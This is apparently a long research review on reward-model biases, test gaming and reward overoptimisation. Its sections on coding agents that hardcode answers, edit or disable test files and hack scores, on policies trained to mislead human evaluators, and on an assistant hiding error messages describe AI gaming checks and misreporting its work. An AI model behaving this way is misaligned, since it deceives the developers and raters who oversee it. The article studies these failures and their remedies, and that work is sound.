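The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but picked the correct one 84 percent of the time when that one was padded. Padding made the four newer models pick the correct answer less often, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, so in some cases a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data, which seem to have gone too far. Padded solutions may deserve somewhat lower scores if the expansion introduced mistakes or if padding makes an answer worse,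 but neither would justify scoring a wrong answer higher.

On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, however, the same newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer answers may be better on that benchmark. But it does show that a model can reward length on some prompts and penalise it on others.

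### Confident wrong answers against hedged correct ones

Hedging is a more consistent problem in the newer models. On multiple-choice maths questions, every model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one less than half the time, and two of the newer models did so only about a quarter of the time. The effect was weaker in other subjects. On a set of general knowledge questions with plausible wrong options, the hedged correct answer won 63 to 78 percent of comparisons in the three 8-billion-parameter models.

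According to Fein and colleagues, a capable reward model should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. A wrong answer that expresses doubt does less harm than one that doesn't. But on the maths questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version more than 99 percent of the time.

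A preference for directness would make sense if it depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer, but on maths it hardly does. The four newer models scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version in at least 99 percent of cases, whether or not they ranked that answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged. The Allen Institute's model did better on the general knowledge questions, scoring the direct version higher 85 percent of the time when its ranking was right and 24 percent when it was wrong.

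Leng and colleagues (2025) ran another test by attaching confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers. Fein and colleagues cite this work for the finding that reward models trained on preferences are commonly biased against uncertainty. Such a model scores the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher, although the rating adds no argument or fact.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded which label the reward model preferred and whether it ranked the correct answer first. In Skywork's Llama model the two correlated at 0.35, so its preferences for confidence contained some information about correctness. The correlation was 0.18 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and almost zero in DeBERTa.

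Confidence, like length, is partly legitimate evidence of a good answer, because writers who know the answer probably hedge less. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to associate directness with correctness. To learn which of the two matters, it would need pairs that compare a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one, and its training data would contain few of these. Nobody appears to have counted such pairs in the newer models' training data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

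### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward models. For length, they averaged the final activations for padded solutions and for short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of length. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

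Here p is the direction, scaled to length 1. The reward model computes its score from h′ as usual, so the score no longer depends on how far an answer lies along p. The researchers did the same for hedging, using answers with and without the hedge.

Removing the length direction narrowed the accuracy gap between short and padded solutions to between 3 and 6.4 points in the newer models, although the improvement on padded solutions was not statistically significant for Skywork's Llama model. In DeBERTa, accuracy on padded solutions fell from 84 to 47 percent, about the same as on short ones. DeBERTa's high accuracy on padded solutions had come from the length shortcut, and removing it did not make the model able to judge maths.

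Removing the hedging direction made hedged correct maths answers beat direct wrong ones more often, in 51 to 78 percent of cases. Afterwards, the models still tended to prefer direct answers when their own ranking was right, but mostly preferred hedged ones when it was wrong.

These corrections barely changed accuracy on RewardBench 2. The average over the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction and stayed at 70.1 percent with the hedging correction. However, the better scores only slightly improved selection. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain, as the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

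Removing too much can discard information along with bias. Completely removing the confidence-label directions raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen model, where it took out mostly bias, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama model, where it took out mostly information. Removing half left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

Three other biases were harder to remove or only partly removable:

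- Sycophancy persisted in all five models. In Skywork's Llama model, removing the direction of agreement reduced siding with wrong users from 31 to 18 percent on one benchmark, but support for users who corrected the model's own mistake fell from 36 to 16 percent.
- Every model scored some language models' writing styles higher than others. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.37 for one pairing, and Fein and colleagues don't expect a single direction to capture style.
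- The position of the correct option in a list affected accuracy in every model. Removing position directions helped in some models and made little difference in others.

### Why no single length correction separates padding from detail

Suppose a reward model gives a 2-point bonus to answers that are 100 tokens longer. On one prompt the extra tokens are padding, and on another they contain five facts the user needs. A penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens removes the padded answer's advantage over the short one, but it also removes the detailed answer's advantage over the incomplete one. A smaller penalty still favors padding, and a larger one puts the incomplete answer ahead of the detailed one.

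Replacing a linear length correction with a curved one doesn't help, because any correction based only on length subtracts the same amount from two answers of the same length. It can change how long answers rank against short ones, but not how a padded answer ranks against a detailed one of equal length. A penalty larger than the reward model's bonus for padding and smaller than its bonus for detail would work, if the model already gave detail the larger bonus. The correction would then depend on the model distinguishing detail from padding based on the text.

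ODIN and the removal of a direction can in principle do more, because they change how the score uses the activations, but they too need examples that separate length from content. The maths solutions provided this by keeping the answer the same while the length changed. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from other answers. Removing it made the Allen Institute's model pick worse answers, which won only 46 percent of length-adjusted comparisons with the uncorrected model's picks. It is also harder to tell which extra words are useful on such prompts.

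In the worked example, training pairs in which the correct answer was shorter showed how much weight to give correctness and length. The equivalent here would be pairs of equally long answers, one padded and one detailed, and pairs in which the shorter answer says just as much. Even these would cover only one feature, length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that spurious features are partly informative about quality and correlated with each other, so suppressing one can shift optimisation to another. For example, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but more overconfident.

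## Why does test gaming go unnoticed?

Test gaming succeeds when the evaluator checks something narrower than the task. Developers want a program that works on every input, but a set of tests covers only a few inputs, and a learned reward model reads the code without running it. Either can give gamed and genuine code the same score, but the two problems need different remedies.

### Two functions that pass the same tests

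The genuine leap-year function and the gamed one, which returns True only for 2000 and 2024, both pass all three tests, so both get full marks. The problem is in the specification, because the tests alone define what counts as good and they don't separate the two functions. More preference data or a larger network wouldn't help, since no part of this reward is learned.

More hidden tests would make the gaming easier to catch. The gamed function is right about every year that isn't a leap year, or about 76 percent of all years, so one hidden test on a random year would catch it only 24 percent of the time, while ten would catch it 94 percent of the time. A single test on a random leap year would almost always be enough, but to choose that test, a developer needs some idea of how the program might fail.

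A learned reward model receives the code as input, and a function this short contains enough information to reveal the gaming. Anyone who knows the leap-year rule can see that a list of two years isn't a general solution. Whether the score reflects this depends on training. If raters saw that both functions passed three tests and didn't read the code, they would have no reason to prefer either one, and the score gap that best fits their choices would be 0. If the preference data contained no gamed code, the model would have had no comparisons showing how much a general solution matters. Better comparisons could fix either problem.

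They wouldn't help if the evidence were missing from the reward model's input. When an agent changes the test file but the reward model receives only the solution, the score can't reflect the change, just as it couldn't reflect the date in the museum example.

### Can a reader see gaming in the code?

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and about 70 percent of the test cases. The agents didn't know about the remaining cases. Language model judges then read each problem and its final solution, and classified the solution as gaming, a heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem, or a legitimate attempt.

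On the 145 problems with sound tests, six of the seven judges missed at most one gamed solution, and three of them missed none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, missed four. But the judges had few chances to fail, because the two agents whose solutions they read, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, together hardcoded answers on only about four of these problems. The researchers also reviewed mostly solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so they could have overlooked gaming that every detector missed.

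The researchers also used the remaining test cases as hidden tests, flagging any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Every hardcoded solution on these problems failed at least one test, but this method didn't flag some of Claude Code's because they failed the visible tests. It also missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed every test because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly, and it wrongly flagged a few legitimate solutions that failed a single hidden test.

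A model can often spot blatant gaming when told to look for it, but a reward model normally gets no such instruction. In the case of misconceptions, asking one reward model to judge factual accuracy made it select truthful answers more often.

Beigi and colleagues provide direct evidence for learned reward models. Among high-scoring code solutions, they counted 2 genuine ones and 303 gamed ones, which suggests the reward model failed to penalise gaming that GPT-4 could recognise. The count doesn't show how often a gamed solution scores as high as a genuine one for the same problem. To find out, researchers would need to score matched pairs, like the two leap-year functions, both with and without the test results in the prompt.

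### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what RLHF does when raters can't observe everything the policy did. Let s be everything that happened in one run and O(s) the part the rater sees. The rater has to guess the rest, and judges the run by its expected value given that guess:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

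Here G is the true value of a run, and B is the probability the rater assigns to each run s′ that could have produced what they saw. Two runs that look the same to the rater get the same G_obs, however much their true values differ.

According to Proposition 4.1 in the paper, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in the observations, RLHF treats a policy as optimal if it maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's runs. The developers wanted to maximise J, the average of G.

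Suppose a rater sees only the test report for the leap-year task, values a genuine program at 1 and any other at 0, and believes that 90 percent of passing programs are genuine. The rater therefore scores every passing program 0.9. If a policy always attempts a genuine solution and succeeds 60 percent of the time, its J_obs is 0.54 and its true average is 0.6. A policy that always games the tests has a J_obs of 0.9 and a true average of 0. Any two passing programs still get the same score, but training favours the gaming policy because it passes more often. If genuine attempts always succeeded, both policies would have a J_obs of 0.9.

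Theorem 4.5 describes what a policy must be like if it is optimal by J_obs but not by J. The argument starts from an identity:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

The two terms on the right are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the policy's runs. We can compare such a policy with one that is optimal by J but not by J_obs. The first has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. The rater must therefore overestimate the first policy's runs more, underestimate them less, or both.

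Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither definition requires intent. The gaming policy here is an example of deceptive inflation because the rater overestimates each of its programs by 0.9 and never overestimates the genuine policy's programs.

In one published example, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean that it hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a failure with a hidden error −6. If the user thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability p, the empty log is worth −6p. That is better than −5 whenever p is below 5/6, so even a user who thinks there is an 80% chance of a hidden failure would prefer the empty log to an honest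 error message.

Overjustification arises when the user is too suspicious when the assistant reports little. In a second example, the assistant prints a long log that the user would rather not read, because a short one would make the user doubt that the software was installed.

The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. A more practical approach is to model what raters can see and what they believe about the rest. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of four small simulated settings, while a version given the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three. To use this approach with real raters, developers would have to know or estimate their beliefs.

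Even knowing those beliefs exactly may not be enough to determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

### Ten minutes to check a program

The theory assumes that the rater can't see some of what happened. A time limit can have a similar effect, since a rater may see the whole program but not have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards.

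In the first task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a policy wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

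The two question-answering policies were trained against learned reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments for this task and one that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming run therefore shows the effect of a weak test-based reward rather than a learned one.

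The table gives the evaluators' results before and after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
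| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but true accuracy barely increased. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

On the programming task, evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 for the untrained policy's and writing slightly more tests. Before training, the policy's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the policy had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full test suite, while the untrained policy's program, which the evaluator had rejected, passed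 58.3 percent.

The trained policy's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators therefore had to rely more on their own tests, which resembled the two tests used to compute the reward.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the correct labels, using the full test suite for programming. Accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards, so reinforcement learning alone probably did not cause the problem. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it depends on only ten evaluators (p = 0.049 for the rise in their error rates).

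Almost anyone could spot the problem with the gamed leap-year function in ten minutes. The programs in this study were wrong in less obvious ways, and a reward model that only reads code would have much the same difficulty as the evaluators.

### Gamed solutions in the training data

Gamed code can also enter a policy's training data before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often take solutions from a stronger model, discard those that fail the tests, and fine-tune the policy on the rest, which can include gamed solutions that passed.

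Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which they could measure the effect exactly. The policy must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its expression into one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the policy can edit both files, it can pass the test without solving the problem. The researchers also evaluated each expression where the policy could not interfere, which gave them the true reward with very little computation. They counted a solution as gamed if it passed the test but was wrong.

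Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 percent, were gamed. In reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on these solutions, two of eight models learned to game the test. When fine-tuning came first, several of the other models began gaming within about 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually gamed more than 96 percent of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero in both conditions, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

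Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of gamed examples between 5 and 20 percent in a fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 examples. Three smaller models started gaming later with 5 percent than with the higher shares.

The fine-tuning examples seem to have shaped the type of gaming too. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on them, disabled the check in nearly every gamed solution. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to game through reinforcement learning alone left the test file untouched and changed the problem's target to a number it could reach. A developer who monitored only the test file would have caught only Qwen2.5-7B.

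The policies also gamed other programming benchmarks that they hadn't trained on. The researchers used a language model to identify gamed solutions on these benchmarks, so this result is less certain than the exact counts on the arithmetic task.

### How often do agents game a score?

Estimates of how often agents game tests vary widely with the task. On the problems with sound tests in *EvilGenie*, Codex hardcoded answers on 0.7 percent, Claude Code on 2.1 percent and Google's Gemini CLI on none. On the nine problems whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement, the rates were 44, 33 and 22 percent, respectively. Gabor and colleagues note that some of these tests are almost impossible to pass honestly. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the higher rates suggest that faulty tests encourage gaming.

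Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *BAITBENCH*, where the shortcut was in the data. They asked seven agents to build models that predict values in artificial tables and to improve the score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, the training data contained near-copies of the public test records or records from the same source, so an agent could look up answers instead of learning a real pattern. This improved the public score but failed on a hidden set without such overlaps. The third task had random labels, so an agent could make a real gain in accuracy on the public set only by fitting those particular labels.

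Language models acting as judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all models, it was 82.5 percent on the task with shared sources, 72.5 percent on the task with near-copies and 16.3 percent on the task with random labels.

The instructions in half the runs warned against such shortcuts, but the rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in their own records in at least 88 percent of the runs that both judges classified as hacking.

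It is debatable whether all of this counts as gaming. Looking up a customer's past values is sound practice if a company will keep serving the same customers, and without the warning an agent had no reason to expect only new customers. The runs with the warning are therefore the stronger evidence. These results also concern shortcuts in data, so they don't measure how often agents game unit tests.

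The hidden set exposed the shortcut, which the public score alone couldn't do. On the two tasks with lookups, prediction error was typically 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public set for runs classified as hacking, and 0.012 higher for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but a developer with only the public score would have missed it.

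### Right answers by wrong methods

A program that checks only the final answer to a maths or science question also gives equal rewards to solutions of different quality. Wang and colleagues warn that such rewards may encourage a model to guess answers and make up the reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that came from guessing, searching or extrapolating a pattern where the question called for a derivation. They classified 8.2 to 44.1 percent of correct answers this way, depending on the model, with GPT-5.5 at 21 percent. Across all solutions, the rate was 2.2 percent on common maths problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

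Ren and colleagues checked their automatic detector against experts' labels for 300 solutions. It found only 61 percent of the solutions that the experts had classified as shortcuts, so the researchers describe their rates as lower bounds. But it also flagged solutions that the experts had accepted. The experts classified 35.2 percent of the solutions as shortcuts and the detector 32.4 percent, so about a third of its flags must have been false alarms. The two rates were close partly because the detector's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, which may not happen for every model.

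When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation, its accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems fell from 50.6 to 37.3 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 percent. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore relied on shortcuts, but some had been properly derived.

Unlike the gamed leap-year function, these shortcuts produce correct answers. One problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given product. The model estimated their size, searched nearby numbers and found the right primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, but the answer would satisfy someone who only wanted the primes. An answer checker's specification is faulty here only if the developers wanted to reward the method as well as the result.

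## What does optimisation do when an exploit ties with a genuine answer?

When an exploit and a genuine answer receive the same score, optimisation makes both more likely, at the expense of lower-scoring answers. Their final shares depend mostly on how often the base policy produced each, so a tie does not by itself favour the exploit.

This follows from the training objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence. If the policy can take any form, the objective has an exact solution:

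$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so for two answers to the same prompt

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

When the scores are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is the same for every β. A KL penalty therefore can't make the genuine answer more likely relative to an exploit that ties with it.

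A small gap in scores may not help much either. Beigi and colleagues reported average scores for genuine answers and exploits that differ by 0.02. With β at 0.05, a lead of that size for the genuine answer multiplies its odds relative to the exploit by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the base policy produces the exploit ten times as often as the genuine answer, the exploit is still almost seven times as common after training.

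### An easy prompt and a hard one

Best-of-N selection shows the effect of the base rates. The numbers in this example are invented, and the results are calculated from them. Suppose 1 percent of the base policy's answers to a coding prompt are exploits, which tie with the genuine solutions for the top score. All other answers score lower, and the selection breaks ties at random. Genuine solutions make up 20 percent of the base policy's answers on an easy prompt, but only 0.1 percent on a hard one.

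If e is the exploits' base rate and g the genuine solutions', the chance of selecting an exploit is

$$\frac{e}{e+g}\left[1-(1-e-g)^N\right]$$

| N | Easy prompt: exploit | Easy prompt: genuine | Hard prompt: exploit | Hard prompt: genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 5% | 93% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 61% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 95% | 91% | 9% |

The reward model makes the same mistake on both prompts, but it does almost no harm on the easy one and severe harm on the hard one. This is an exact version of Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that policies drift towards whatever is easier to produce than real quality. It also fits the results of *EvilGenie*, where coding agents hardcoded answers far more often on problems whose tests were almost impossible to pass honestly.

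Breaking the tie helps only if the policy can produce a genuine solution. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.02 works as well as a lead of 2 once both kinds of answer are in the sample. But on the hard prompt, about 90 percent of samples of 100 answers contain no genuine solution. A slight lead for genuine solutions therefore reduces the exploits' share only from 61 to 57 percent at N = 100, but from 91 to 37 percent at N = 1,000.

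Reinforcement learning may widen the ratio between tied answers instead of preserving it. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number per answer, each answer's update is proportional to how often the policy produces it, so an exploit ten times as common as the genuine solution initially gets an update ten times as large. Training with a KL penalty would eventually settle at the exact solution, but a real run may stop long before that.

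### Which behaviours become more common

Shapira and colleagues generalise this reasoning to any behaviour. Let g(x, y) be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight, e^{r/β}, than answers that don't. Exploits on the hard prompt meet this condition even though they tie with genuine answers, because nearly 99 percent of the answers score lower. But if every answer to a prompt either endorses the user's false belief or corrects it, and all get the same score, the covariance is zero and sycophancy stays at its base rate. Exact ties are therefore a greater problem where most honest attempts fail,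 as on hard coding problems.

The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's base rate. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation effectively does not amplify the behaviour when the base policy assigns high probability to the right answer regardless of what the user believes. That holds for moderate optimisation, but in the example above, strong optimisation raised the share of exploits from 1 percent of answers to 91 percent.

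Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, where the change in a behaviour is approximately the covariance between the behaviour and the score itself, divided by β. For sycophancy on a single prompt, the direction of the change then depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average score.

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse which kind of answer the policy favours. Suppose half of the base policy's answers agree with the user and all score 1, while 99 percent of the corrections score 0 and the remaining 1 percent score 3. Agreement has a much higher average score, and with β at 1 its share rises from 50 to 70 percent. Its share is 60 percent with β at 0.5, but only 3 percent with β at 0.25, because the rare corrections that score 3 then make up most of the policy's answers. Likewise, a reward model that favours corrections on average may still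 produce a sycophantic policy if a few agreeing answers score extremely well.

Theorem 3 is the equivalent for best-of-N:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\ Q^{N-1}\right)$$

Q(x, y) is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. As N grows, Q^(N−1) approaches zero for all but the highest-ranked answers. The proof assumes that no two sampled answers tie for the top score, so the formula doesn't directly apply to the coding example. Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties, and the formula then gives the percentages in the table.

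In a test by Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N raised sycophancy only on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers had measured those averages on answers from a different model, so the average gap carried over between models, and rare extreme scores didn't overturn its prediction. The test is weaker evidence about training, though the researchers also found that the policy was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

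### How ties can make quality rise and then fall

Averaged over many prompts, the true reward often rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and the training curves of Beigi and colleagues had this shape. It can happen even when the reward model scores exploits only as highly as genuine answers.

For example, suppose there are equal numbers of the easy and hard prompts above. The reward model gives 1 to exploits and genuine solutions and 0 to everything else. The true quality is 1 for a genuine solution, 0 for an exploit and 0.5 for any other answer, such as an honest partial attempt.

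| N | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Selection quickly finds the genuine solutions on the easy prompts, which produces the early gain. On the hard prompts, it keeps replacing partial attempts with exploits long after the easy prompts have stopped improving. By N = 1,000, average quality is lower than at the start, although the reward model never scored an exploit above a genuine solution.

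Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted formulas to such curves, using a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and smaller ones as proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gold score changed as follows:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

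For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. If the gold score peaked at N = 16, then under the formula it would fall back to its starting level only at about N = 4,200.

Reinforcement learning improved the gold score and overoptimised more slowly than best-of-N as KL divergence increased. A KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score.

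Later work supports the general shape of these curves in other settings:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.
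- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* added the amount of preference data to the law. The new version explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in its experiments, which covered best-of-N and a method that reweights the policy's answers by their scores.
- Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, fitted the best-of-N formula to 14 public reward models on maths problems, using the correctness of the final answer as the true reward.

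For each reward model, Kim and colleagues measured the area between the fitted curves for the proxy reward and the true reward, relative to the area under the true reward curve. This measure of overoptimisation predicted well how policies performed after best-of-N or PPO, but computing it took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model. They looked for a test that needed fewer runs and would predict this measure.

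A test that paired human solutions with those of a GPT-4 version without preference training predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.03 with one of the two policies), partly because the two kinds of solution differed so much in length. A test that paired one correct solution with one wrong solution from a randomly chosen model reached an r² of 0.82, which rose to 0.94 when the correct solution had to outscore nine wrong ones. The harder test is closer to best-of-N, where a single wrong answer with a very high score is enough to spoil the selection.

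### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty can also fail because of the reward model's largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed over the base policy's answers, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired, while its true reward is no better than the base policy's.

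A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing an answer that the reward model hugely overrates. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 half a percent of the time gains at least about 5 points of average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.07. Giving answers with errors above 1,000,000 just 0.0005 percent of the time achieves the same gain at a KL divergence of only 0.00014. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 5 at either threshold.

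Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. Training may not produce them, because it would first have to sample answers that the base policy almost never gives.

The result for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is a hard condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues give an example of errors that are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are not independent of quality. In their example, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for answers within 1 point of the average have a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

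But selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to its starting level. Only about one answer in a billion has a true quality above 6, but about one in 740 of the mediocre answers has an error above 6. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers. Exploits are more like this example than like independent noise, because the errors are concentrated in answers with particular features.

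To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for answers from a Llama model mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so extreme scores could still exist elsewhere.

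Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely reason is that errors and true quality are related, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting scores to a fixed range, but this can bring high scores closer together. For example, the logistic function turns scores of 5 and 8 into 0.993 and 0.9997, which reduces a gap of 3 to less than 0.01. Unless developers also reduce β, optimisation will then treat the two answers almost the same.

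### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Since optimisation gives the most weight to the highest scores, mistakes there should do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise. They assume that the true reward of the base policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward is too, but possibly in a different order. If q(u) is the true reward of an answer with score u, training produces a weighted average of q, with weights w that grow exponentially with the score:

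$$\text{average true reward} = \int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The KL divergence depends only on β, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the base policy. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63 percent of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1 percent.

The next table shows the formula's results for three reward models. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order within the bottom half, and one reverses the order within the top half.

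| β | Correct ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The two kinds of mistake reduce the gain by about the same amount under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, mistakes in the bottom half hardly matter, while those in the top half remove almost all of the gain. Both faulty models misrank the same number of pairs, so they would score the same on a test that counts correctly ranked pairs from the base policy.

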